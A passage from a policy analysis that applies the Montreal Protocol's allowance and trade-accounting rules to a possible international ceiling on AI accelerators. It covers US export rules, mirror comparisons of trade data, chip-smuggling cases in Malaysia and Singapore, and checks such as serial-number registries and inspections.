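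EPA refused to simplify the system because of this kind of fraud. Producers had complained that they lost orders while waiting for their allowances. The company in the example has the same problem after its export, since it still has 20 production allowances but can make only 10 tonnes until EPA replies. In 1994 the agency considered dropping the consumption allowance requirement for goods made for export, and four commenters preferred this. EPA said in the final rule that it kept the old procedure because it wanted the export documents. It believed that people were importing chemicals and pretending to export them again to avoid a tax. Some of the exports never took place, and some of the containers held other materials.

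Recovered allowances expire on 31 December of the year of export, according to EPA's *HFC Allocation Rule Reporting Instructions* (2023). A company that ships on 20 December may therefore hear from EPA too late to use them. The export still lowers national consumption, so the country ends the year slightly below its ceiling.

Companies can also sell allowances to one another. A company that sells 100 HFC allowances gives up 105, so every sale lowers the national total a little.

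The European Union's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases counts gas against companies' quotas at a different point. Producers and importers hold quotas for placing HFCs on the EU market, which roughly means supplying them there for the first time. Gas that they supply directly for export uses no quota if nobody else in the EU receives it first, so they do not have to wait to get quota back. But if a distributor buys gas on the EU market and later exports it, nobody gets the quota back. The EU also requires quota for the HFCs inside imported refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps, while US allowances cover only gas in bulk containers. A ceiling on AI chips would need a rule closer to the EU's to cover accelerators imported inside servers.

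### Who would hold the allowances for accelerators

Applying this system to accelerators is again an inference. In the earlier example with all five countries inside the agreement, suppose that a US company designed the 1,000 accelerators made in Taiwan, and that American cloud companies buy the servers that a contractor builds in Mexico. If every country copied the HFC rules but also counted accelerators in servers, the designer would use no allowances, because it neither makes nor imports the chips. The companies in the table would use consumption allowances issued by their own governments.

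| Hypothetical account | Who spends the allowances | Spent | Recovered on export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Packaging company | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mexico | Server factory | 600 | 590 |
| United States | Importers of record | 890 | 0 |
| Malaysia | Dealer | 100 | 40 |
| China | Importer | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | 2,630 | 1,630 |

The companies spend 2,630 allowances and recover 1,630. The difference of 1,000 equals the number of accelerators made. The packaging company also spends 1,000 Taiwanese production allowances, which it does not recover.

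The HFC rules return allowances only for exports to a "foreign country", which they define as an entity recognised as a sovereign nation. Read literally, this definition excludes Taiwan, so under the same rule for chips, an American company that sent accelerators to a Taiwanese server factory would get no allowances back. A chip agreement that admits customs territories would need a wider definition.

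A bigger difficulty is that companies have to use allowances before they can recover them. Taiwan's consumption in the example is zero, so a ceiling set at that level would give the packaging company no allowances to make its first chip. If production is steady and the company recovers each allowance four weeks after making the chip, it needs a stock of about 77 allowances. The Mexican factory might keep each accelerator for eight weeks and then wait three more for its government to check the export papers. It would need a stock of about 127 allowances, although Mexico's consumption is only 10.

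The HFC rules contain a small precedent for solving this. EPA gives one company, Iofina Chemical, special allowances for 3,000 weighted tonnes a year from 2026 to 2030. The company needs no consumption allowances for this output but must export all of it in the calendar year it is made. Governments could issue similar export-only allowances to packaging companies and server factories and record the serial number of each accelerator. A factory that sold an accelerator domestically would have to use an ordinary allowance. Governments would need to loosen the same-year condition, because otherwise every plant would have to export all its remaining stock by 31 December.

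### Charging the designer, the importer or the data-centre owner

A government could also require chip designers to hold the allowances. This would involve the fewest companies, and designers know the exact performance of every model. But they often do not know where their chips end up. Nvidia, for example, can only estimate what share of its sales to Taiwanese customers goes on to the United States and Europe. A country such as Malaysia would also have to enforce its ceiling against a company in California, and a designer that held the country's allowances could decide which of its customers there got chips. Designers would be more useful for helping governments check importers' declarations, because they could supply serial numbers and the performance of each model.

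One advantage of counting accelerators against the data-centre owner's allowance is that the owner knows where they run. This would also suit a government that cares most about who controls the computing. However, the Montreal formula counts an accelerator when it enters the country, which may be months before anyone installs it, so a dealer could fill a warehouse without using any allowance. If the owner later sold the accelerators to another data centre in the same country, officials would have to make sure they were not counted again against the buyer's allowance, because national consumption had not changed.

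The importer of record, the company that customs holds responsible for a shipment, would spend allowances when the formula counts the goods. But it may be a freight agent or a shell company with nothing to lose. The HFC rules therefore define "importer" broadly, to include the consignee, the actual owner and anyone who has acquired the right to take the goods out of a bonded warehouse. All of them are liable for an import without allowances unless they can show that the importer of record spent the allowances or that an exemption applied. Every kilogram is a separate violation. Under the same rule for accelerators, a cloud company that received a shipment through a shell company would share the liability. Making the importer of record spend the allowances is probably the best of the three options for imports, with the packaging company spending them for production.

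Allowances can first go to a company other than the one that must eventually use them. Under the HFC rules, makers of asthma inhalers, chip plants that use the gases for etching and a few other users receive special allowances and pass them to the producers or importers that supply their gases. A government could likewise give accelerator allowances to companies that run data centres, which could pass them to whoever imports their servers. The importer would still have to show the allowances at the border.

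Who receives the first allowances matters more for accelerators than it did for CFCs. Baselines taken from past imports would favour companies that bought early, and a new AI company would have to buy allowances from its competitors. EPA met a milder form of this problem with HFCs and set aside a pool for new importers, each of which could get up to 0.2 million weighted tonnes for each of 2022 and 2023. They could not sell these allowances, and companies that shared owners or family ties with an existing holder could not apply. Both rules would be useful for chips, since otherwise a large buyer could set up several new companies to collect their allowances.

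### The AI Diffusion Rule's country allocations

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to setting national ceilings for AI chips. According to its preamble, exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for low-risk cases. The rule applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to some slower chips with high performance for their area.

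Companies based in 18 allies, including Taiwan, Japan and Germany, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The strict rules for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo did not change. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole of 2025 to 2027, according to a summary on the legal site LexBlog. That is about 50,000 H100-equivalents. BIS could double the figure for some countries.

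Licence applications would usually succeed until a country had used up its allocation and usually fail after that. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that India and the Solomon Islands had the same allocation, and predicted a "compliance nightmare". Exporters had to attach a purchase order or similar contract showing the real volume, so they could not reserve part of an allocation for customers they did not have.

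Many large buyers fell outside these allocations. A company that met the security standards of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could become a "validated end user", and chips exported to it would no longer count against the country where its data centre stood. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that some validated companies would have their own allocation in the host country. The owner of the computing hardware had to apply for this status, even if other companies ran the building or its security. BIS thus chose something close to the data-centre owner as the responsible company.

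This approach was never tested. Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026.

### Cumulative ceilings and re-exports

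Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS planned to count exports and re-exports to a country against a single allocation for the whole three years, whereas the Montreal formula covers each calendar year separately and subtracts the country's own exports.

BIS called the allocation an "installed base", which suggests that chips leaving a country should free up room for new ones. But its public explanation of the rule mentions no such credit, and the dashboard it set up was to show the TPP "licensed to date". The difference would be large for a re-export hub. Suppose Malaysia imports 100 accelerators every year and re-exports 40. A netted ceiling of 60 a year would cover this trade, but a ceiling of 180 on all shipments over three years would run out before the end of the second year.

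| Hypothetical Malaysia | Imports | Re-exports | Netted consumption (ceiling 60 a year) | Shipments counted so far (ceiling 180 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Second year | 100 | 40 | 60 | 200 |
| Third year | 100 | 40 | 60 | 300 |

Malaysia can continue this trade indefinitely under the netted ceiling. Under the ceiling on shipments, it reaches the limit in the tenth month of the second year, when it has kept only 108 accelerators. Mexico keeps 10 accelerators a year, so a matching three-year ceiling would be 30, and its server factories import that many in 18 days. The Diffusion Rule had a separate licence exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which would presumably have exempted such factories. An exemption for assembly can partly replace netting, but it does not help a dealer who re-exports loose chips.

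A ceiling without credits for exports also counts some accelerators more than once. If the Malaysian dealer sells 40 to India, those 40 count against both countries' ceilings. This would push buyers to order directly from the maker rather than through hubs, which might suit a government worried about chips being diverted from hubs.

Giving no credit for exports also makes the frauds that EPA feared pointless, because neither the dealer nor the country would regain room under its limit by faking an export. Subtracting exports is fairer to honest hubs, but it rewards false papers and so needs much better checks on whether the chips arrived.

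If BIS had given credit for re-exports, the allocation would have worked much like a ceiling on a three-year average. It would have allowed for goods held from one year into the next, but a country could still have imported its whole allocation at the start of the three years.

Unlike the Montreal formula, the Diffusion Rule set no ceiling for the United States or the 18 allies, and it did not count accelerators that a country made for itself. The sum of its allocations would therefore not have been a limit on the world's supply.

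### The US rules in late 2026

Current US rules set no national quantities. Exporters need licences for some destinations and customers, and officials decide on the applications. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that exporters also need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operate.

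In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider some chip sales to China case by case. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, about 1.3 times the H100's, and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for the fact that TPP doesn't account for memory.

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) adds that the rule restored earlier licence requirements for countries on several US security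 lists. The rule also formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, which BIS said had "never been enforced". Nvidia halted chip shipments to South-East Asia after the new rule, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

The only quantity in the rule applies to data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, may provide up to 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents) to Chinese and other restricted customers before it needs BIS's approval. This limits who uses the chips but does not cap how many Malaysia or Thailand may have.

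These licences cover re-exports as well as exports, so BIS will see some of the trade that a netted account would need to record. A dealer in Malaysia needs permission to sell 40 accelerators to a buyer in Thailand, for example. But the sale earns no credit, because there is no Malaysian total to subtract it from.

BIS would also miss some shipments if it relied on licences alone. Companies headquartered in the United States, and their foreign subsidiaries, need no licence for shipments to the five countries, as long as the exporter reports them. If 50 of the 60 accelerators that Malaysia keeps go to an American cloud company's data centre there, only the other 10 need a licence. The Montreal formula would count all 60 as Malaysia's consumption, whoever owns them, so a treaty office would have to combine BIS's licences with the exporters' reports.

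## Checking the records and finding missing chips

If companies get allowances back for exporting, some will report exports that never happened, and their government will have little reason to check, because those exports lower the country's calculated consumption. The parties to the Montreal Protocol relied on annual reports and licences to keep the figures accurate. Only later did they compare one country's figures with another's, and they found large discrepancies. The parties to a chip agreement could expect discrepancies too, since evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many accelerators are not at the locations recorded in their paperwork, though much of that evidence is still allegation.

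### How the ozone treaty collected trade data

Every party reports its production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat each year. The secretariat calculates consumption from these figures but does not audit them. Brack and colleagues found in 2006 that the treaty had no formal procedure for verifying the figures, and that a country might take them from company returns, licences, customs data or estimates. In developing countries, the UN agencies that helped with phase-outs often carried out yearly audits. Scientists could also compare the reported world total with the amount of CFCs in the air, although this could not show which country had made a mistake. A chip agreement would lack that check because accelerators leave no trace in the atmosphere.

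CFC smuggling appeared in the mid-1990s, and in 1997 the parties added Article 4B, which requires countries to license imports and exports. A trader has to apply before shipping and state the quantity and the countries involved. By the end of 2005, 144 parties had a licensing system, but the treaty does not define one, so the systems varied a lot. An Argentine licence covered a single shipment and expired after 20 days, while Indian licences lasted a year. Argentina's computer system also alerted officials if an importer had not used a permit within 30 days. Most governments paid less attention to exports than to imports, and only three of the nine developing countries in one evaluation licensed exports.

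To compare two countries' figures, the secretariat needs to know who traded with whom. The parties decided in 1995 that exporters should report destinations, and in 2005 they extended this to every controlled substance, including those in mixtures. Import reports gave only a total for each substance until a later decision added an annex where importers can name the exporting country, but filling it in is voluntary. So the secretariat may know where an exporter sent its goods without knowing whether the importer's figures match.

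Some countries in South and South-East Asia also used informal prior consent, in which the exporting country checks with the importing country before a shipment leaves. China joined this arrangement, cut its registered exporters from more than 13 to five, and made them prove that the buyer could legally import the goods. In 2005 the parties urged all countries that exported CFCs for developing countries' basic needs to get written confirmation from the importing government before shipping. Many importing governments never replied. EU companies asked twice and then shipped anyway, and the United States decided not to apply the recommendation.

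### How far the figures disagreed

The secretariat first compared all reported imports with all reported exports in 2004, using figures for 1997 to 2002.

| Reported trade, 1997–2002 | Imports | Exports | Exports compared with imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All substances, tonnes | 2,219,659 | 2,102,111 | 5.3% lower |
| All substances, weighted tonnes | 1,156,267 | 1,011,017 | 12.6% lower |
| CFCs, tonnes | 432,587 | 377,554 | 12.7% lower |
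| Carbon tetrachloride, tonnes | 432,519 | 375,448 | 13.2% lower |
| Methyl chloroform, tonnes | 149,583 | 151,052 | 1.0% higher |

The gap more than doubles when the tonnes are weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The secretariat suspected that exporters and importers sometimes named different substances for the same shipment. Customs officials in one large importing country, for example, had recorded the refrigerant HCFC-22 as CFC-12, which has about 18 times the ozone-depleting potential. For methyl chloroform, the six-year totals nearly match only because large errors cancelled out. Reported exports were 23 per cent below imports in 2000 and 74 per cent above them in 2002.

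If recorded imports exceed recorded exports, national consumption figures add up to more than world production. The treaty's technical panel found such an excess in every year from 1994 to 2002. In 1995 the excess for CFCs was 27,000 weighted tonnes, about a tenth of world consumption. The panel could not tell whether countries had overstated their consumption or understated their production.

Some pairs of countries disagreed far more. Brack and colleagues reproduce the worst cases from a UN study of Asian trade in CFCs, in which no pair's records matched in any year. China recorded exports of 1,529 tonnes to Indonesia in 2004, but Indonesia recorded imports of 248. India recorded exports of 3,472 tonnes to Thailand in 2001, but Thailand recorded imports of 877. The importer's figure could also be higher than the exporter's. Thailand recorded imports of 1,653 tonnes from China in 2001, but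 China recorded exports of only 308.

Nobody established what caused the gaps. Apart from wrong codes, the likely causes include confusion between transit and re-export, missing export licences, and customs services that would not share data with environment ministries. Smuggling was probably another cause. Brack and colleagues put illegal trade in CFCs at 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade, and China had reported exports to many Indonesian companies when Indonesia had licensed only one importer. Honest mistakes can produce gaps as large as those caused by smuggling, so investigators can use a gap as a starting point but not as proof of smuggling by itself.

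### What a mirror comparison catches

A mirror comparison checks one country's reported exports against its partner's reported imports. It catches some failures and misses others, as the earlier example shows. Taiwan makes 1,000 accelerators and sends 100 to Malaysia, where a dealer re-exports 40 to China. All five countries are members. The table leaves out the shipments to Mexico and the United States, which do not change.

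| Hypothetical records | Correct account | False export of 40 | Unrecorded arrival of 100 | Unrecorded departure of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Malaysia's imports from Taiwan | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Malaysia's exports to China | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| China's imports from Malaysia | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaysia's consumption | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
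| China's consumption | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for all five countries | 1,000 | 960 | 900 | 1,000 |

In the false export case, all 100 accelerators stay in Malaysia, but Malaysia claims to have sent 40 to China. Its own records look the same as they would if the export were real. The mirror comparison exposes the claim because China reports no imports, and the world total is 40 short. Cargo still at sea at year's end would cause the same gap, so officials would have to wait for the next year's reports before accusing anyone.

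The unrecorded arrival lowers the total to 900, just as an uncounted free zone would. The comparison shows that the discrepancy is between Taiwan's records and Malaysia's, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

A mirror comparison cannot catch chips that leave one country for another without either recording the shipment. Malaysia records the 100 accelerators when they arrive, and 40 then leave for China unrecorded. Taiwan's and Malaysia's records of their trade both show 100, Malaysia's and China's both show zero, and the total is still the correct 1,000. Only a physical count would show that Malaysia has 60 accelerators instead of 100. Malaysia's government has a reason to order a count, because the missing 40 still count against its ceiling.

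If only China records those 40, the comparison works again, and the total rises to 1,040. Something like this may have happened. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

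The gap between the import and export records is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. Import statistics often list the country where goods were made, while export statistics usually list their next destination. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to China through a dealer in a third country, China could record them as coming from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to the third country. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, but these could hardly explain a sixfold difference.

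This comparison may have worked only because China has no ceiling on its imports. The restrictions are American, so Chinese customs officers presumably had little reason to keep the servers out of their statistics. If an agreement limited China's consumption, each recorded server would use up part of the ceiling, so the figures might become less complete once other governments started relying on them.

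### Customs data on AI chips

Customs services classify goods with an international system of six-digit codes that was not designed for AI. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a February 2026 Federal Reserve note by de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, describes where it falls short. The code for processors covers both AI chips and ordinary ones. The United States has a longer code specifically for GPUs, but imports under it are far below what Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest, probably because most GPUs cross the border inside graphics cards or servers.

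To solve this, the note adds up trade under three codes, which cover servers, other computer units, and computer parts. World trade in these came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65 per cent from a year earlier. That total still includes non-AI goods, such as graphics cards for gaming, and misses AI goods filed under other codes.

Even the two countries at the centre of this trade classify it differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan reported about $13 billion of trade with each other under the three codes combined. The United States put most of it under the server code, whereas Taiwan put more under each of the other two. A mirror comparison of servers alone would have shown a large gap, although there may have been no missing goods. Combining the codes removes most of this problem, but it mixes complete servers with parts that may contain no accelerator.

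Customs data also record value and weight, but these aren't enough to work out computing performance. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, against $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. At about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, the March 2025 total would buy roughly 7,500 servers containing 60,000 accelerators. If the servers held newer models, there would be fewer accelerators, each with a higher weighting in the formula. If many were ordinary servers, there would be far fewer accelerators. The surge could reflect a boom in Malaysian data centres or re-export to other countries.

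More detailed customs codes would help, but they take years to spread. The ozone parties also struggled with broad codes, and in 2003 the World Customs Organisation, which runs the code system, recommended national subdivisions for more of the chemicals. Three years later, only eight of 53 customs services had reported adopting them. A chip agreement would do better to collect model names and serial numbers through its own licences and use customs values as a rough cross-check. Neither source helps if the declaration is false, because servers labelled as something else don't appear in the statistics for servers.

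### The cases in Malaysia and Singapore

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there (Fortune, 2025). Later that year, Malaysia began requiring permits to export, transit or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin.

Customs officers have since caught some shipments without permits. On 15 October 2026 they inspected cargo in the free trade zone at the country's main airport and seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipping papers described the servers as electric components. The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, but officials named neither. Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate that it blames for five smuggling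 attempts, including one in June that ended with the seizure of 72 servers. The syndicate's role was still under investigation.

If each server held eight accelerators, the two seizures would total about 800 accelerators. Trade statistics would probably not have revealed the shipments, because the goods were in transit and wrongly described.

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip about servers that had gone to Malaysia and possibly beyond (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). Investigators preliminarily found that servers from the American companies Dell and Super Micro, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). On 1 July 2026, four companies faced charges of false representation.

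On 13 November the authorities brought 41 charges against an officer of two other companies for allegedly consenting to money laundering by those companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Police say the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International, one of the four charged in July, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026)). With eight accelerators each, the servers would hold 7,336 in total. Five people and six companies now face charges. These are not convictions, and they do not establish where the servers ended up.

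The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

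Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The 50,000 is therefore the number of chips that one audit failed to find, and nobody has shown publicly that they left the region.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that in the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place.

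Malaysia has been slower to reach conclusions. In April 2025, its police began investigating alleged chip diversion. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that the home minister called the inquiry very complex and announced no findings. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the trade ministry was also working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had re-exported any chips.

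On 1 December the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) quotes his complaint that "we don't even know who are importing these chips". One reason may be that the 2025 permits apply to chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it, but not to chips that stay. A country in that position would have export figures but no reliable import figures, so it could not calculate its consumption.

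### Estimates of smuggled chips

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200 chips have entered mainland China legally since the United States began allowing their sale there in December 2025.

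Epoch AI used a model to make its own estimate, a range of plausible totals. The estimate counts chips and servers physically moved into China, but not computing that Chinese customers rent abroad. Its evidence on chips redirected to China comes mainly from public indictments and news reports. The middle of its range is somewhat higher than the figures from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but each estimate lies well within the others' margins of error.

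That agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the researchers probably relied on many of the same cases. Indictments and news stories also cover only discovered smuggling, so any total depends on a guess about the rest. A single unproven claim can greatly affect an estimate. Grunewald cites a report, based on two people's accounts, that one businesswoman helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, equal to more than half of Tavenner's figure of 450,000.

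Trade records support only part of the 450,000 total. If the whole $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures consisted of smuggled servers at the H100 price, it would represent about 100,000 accelerators, less than a quarter of that total. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the research organisation C4ADS, uses South-East Asian trade data and Chinese government and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through South-East Asia. The true number is still very uncertain, but the cases together suggest that it is not small.

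### Which checks would find the missing chips

A chip agreement could add four kinds of checks to mirror comparison. No source tests these checks against the three failures in the example, so the ratings in this table are inferences.

| Check | False export | Unrecorded arrival | Unrecorded departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror comparison | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serial-number registry | Yes, and identifies the chips | Yes, and identifies the chips | Only if a missing chip turns up elsewhere |
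| Delivery confirmation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Location checks | Yes, if the chips are running | Yes, if the chips are running | Often |
| Inspections | If inspectors visit the right site | If inspectors visit the right site | Yes |

A registry would list every accelerator's serial number from the packaging plant onwards, along with the country that last recorded the chip. For the false export, it would list the 40 specific chips that were recorded as leaving Malaysia but never recorded as arriving anywhere. If one of them later turned up in a Malaysian data centre, the export claim would be hard to defend. Some CFC producers stamped serial numbers on their cylinders, but those numbers identified only the container, not the gas inside, while a chip can carry its own number.

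Companies will probably object that a registry would let competitors see how many chips they own. The EU's ozone database limited what officials in each member state could see, so they could not verify the licence for a shipment that arrived through a country other than the one that issued the licence. A central office could avoid this by answering yes or no when a customs officer asks about a serial number, without showing the rest of the owner's records.

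Delivery confirmation would let a country subtract an export only after the importing country had confirmed its arrival. In the false export example, Malaysia could not subtract the 40, so its consumption would be 100. In the unrecorded arrival example, Taiwan could not subtract the 100 and would have a strong reason to find out what had happened to them. The total would be 1,000 in both cases. The rule would also discourage governments from confirming false exports as a favour, because a country that confirms chips it never received uses up part of its own ceiling.

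The ozone parties' experience suggests that many governments would not answer requests for written confirmation. Under a strict rule, Taiwan would be penalized for Malaysia's slow paperwork. A sensible compromise would be to give the importing country a deadline and let the central office send inspectors if the country missed it. The volume of trade should not be an obstacle, since even the March 2025 surge would amount to about 7,500 servers if all were eight-GPU machines. The American exporters' reports already contain some of the information Malaysia is asking for, so sharing them would be an easy first step.

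Location checks can detect an unrecorded departure without a site visit. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China, but not Singapore or parts of Thailand and Indonesia. The method is therefore better suited to enforcing export controls against a distant country than to determining which of several neighbouring countries with separate accounts has a chip. Chips in storage cannot respond, so a missing response would be a reason to inspect, not proof that a chip had left.

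Inspectors can detect a large loss by checking a small random sample. Suppose they pick five serial numbers at random from the 100 accelerators recorded in Malaysia and ask to see those chips. If 40 of the 100 are missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is about 93 per cent. If only four are missing, the chance is about 19 per cent, and the inspectors would have to check 48 chips to raise it to 93 per cent. Sampling works only with a reliable registry, since otherwise the owner could choose which chips to show.

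Electricity use is a cruder check. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in an alleged smuggling case. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres had a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. An office that compared recorded imports with the available power could have sent inspectors there early.

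The Megaspeed audit shows why the choice of inspector matters. Nvidia had sold the chips it was counting and had an interest in finding them. Outsiders still have no published count to check its statement against. Inspectors from the agreement's own office would need access to warehouses as well as data centres. They should publish how many chips they expected to find, how many they saw, and how many they could not account for.

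## Used chips, installed stocks and rented computing

Even if inspectors found every accelerator where the records put it, the Montreal formula would leave out those that arrived in earlier years and still work, because it counts only what a country takes in during one year. It also counts each accelerator in the country where it is located, even if its users are in another. If a chip agreement copied the ozone rule for used goods, second-hand accelerators could move between countries without changing either country's figures.

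### What a country already has

A country's installed stock is all the working accelerators in it on a given date. It changes each year as follows:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

The stock therefore grows by calculated consumption and shrinks by retirements. A hypothetical country with 500 accelerators that makes, buys and sells none this year has a consumption of zero, even if all 500 run day and night. A neighbour that buys its first 10 has a consumption of 10.

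A ceiling on consumption therefore takes years to affect the stock. Suppose a country bought its first 100 accelerators last year and 400 this year, and each works for five years. The table shows its stock under three ceilings, if it always buys as many as the ceiling allows.

| Accelerators installed at the end of | Ceiling of 400 a year | Ceiling of 200 a year | No new accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
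| This year | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Year 1 | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| Year 2 | 1,300 | 900 | 500 |
| Year 3 | 1,700 | 1,100 | 500 |
| Year 4 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Year 5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Freezing consumption at this year's level, as the Montreal Protocol first did with CFCs, would let the stock quadruple. Halving consumption would still let the stock double. Many real countries are probably in a similar position, because their purchases have grown so fast that much of their stock is recent.

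Ozone-depleting chemicals also stay in equipment for years. In 2024, long after most countries had stopped making CFCs, the treaty's technical panel was still working on what to do with refrigerants already in use. A briefing note for a workshop that year lists the panel's topics, which include preventing leaks and recovering, recycling and destroying the gases (*Introduction to Life-Cycle Refrigerant Management* (2024)).

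Chips and chemicals differ partly in degree, but the purpose of the limit matters more. A kilogram of CFC does its damage once, when it leaks, so limiting supply also limits the total damage. Computing does not use up an accelerator. One that runs for five years does five times as much work as an identical one that runs for one year, but the formula counts each as one accelerator. A ceiling on consumption therefore limits how fast a country adds computing capacity, but does not directly limit how much it has.

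Governments that care about the total could cap the stock. They would need an initial count, which the registers of declared data centres in the AI treaty drafts could mostly supply, and could then update it with each year's trade figures. Subtracting exports works for stocks too, since an exported accelerator moves from one country's stock to another's.

Retirements are harder to record. Accelerators lose value quickly, so owners often have reason to replace working ones. If a country is at its stock ceiling of 500, each retirement makes room for a new accelerator. A company could declare 100 old ones retired, leave them running in another building and buy 100 more, and the country would have 600. A stock ceiling therefore needs a strict rule about what counts as retired.

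### Used accelerators

Under UNEP's *Decision IV/24*, adopted in 1992, imports and exports of used and recycled chemicals do not affect a country's consumption, though countries must still report them. The decision annulled a rule from the ozone parties' first meeting that counted trade in used chemicals toward consumption, just like trade in new ones. The Ozone Secretariat's import form has a separate column for used and recycled chemicals.

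The new rule leaves no chemicals uncounted, because each was already counted when new, in the country that took it in. It also encourages recycling, since a country can import recycled refrigerant without using up its limit. The parties wanted recycled chemicals to replace new ones. According to UNEP's report of the 1992 meeting, they decided that, after a phase-out, countries could make more of a chemical for essential uses only if existing stocks, including recycled material, could not supply enough.

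That reasoning is weaker for chips. Reusing halon adds no bromine beyond what its manufacture already added, but reusing an accelerator that its owner would otherwise have scrapped adds years of computing.

Suppose country A sells all of its 500 used accelerators, each with a weight of 1, to country B, which had none. Neither country makes or trades any others that year.

| Treatment of used accelerators | A's consumption | B's consumption | A's stock after the sale | B's stock after the sale |
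|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as under decision IV/24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Counted like new ones | −500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

If used goods are left out, all 500 accelerators move to B without changing either country's account. If B had a ceiling of 100 a year, it would have acquired five years' worth at once, and none would count toward its ceiling. Dealers could also get around B's ceiling by importing new accelerators into a hub with room under its own, running them for a week and selling them to B as used. The accelerators would stay in the hub's account permanently.

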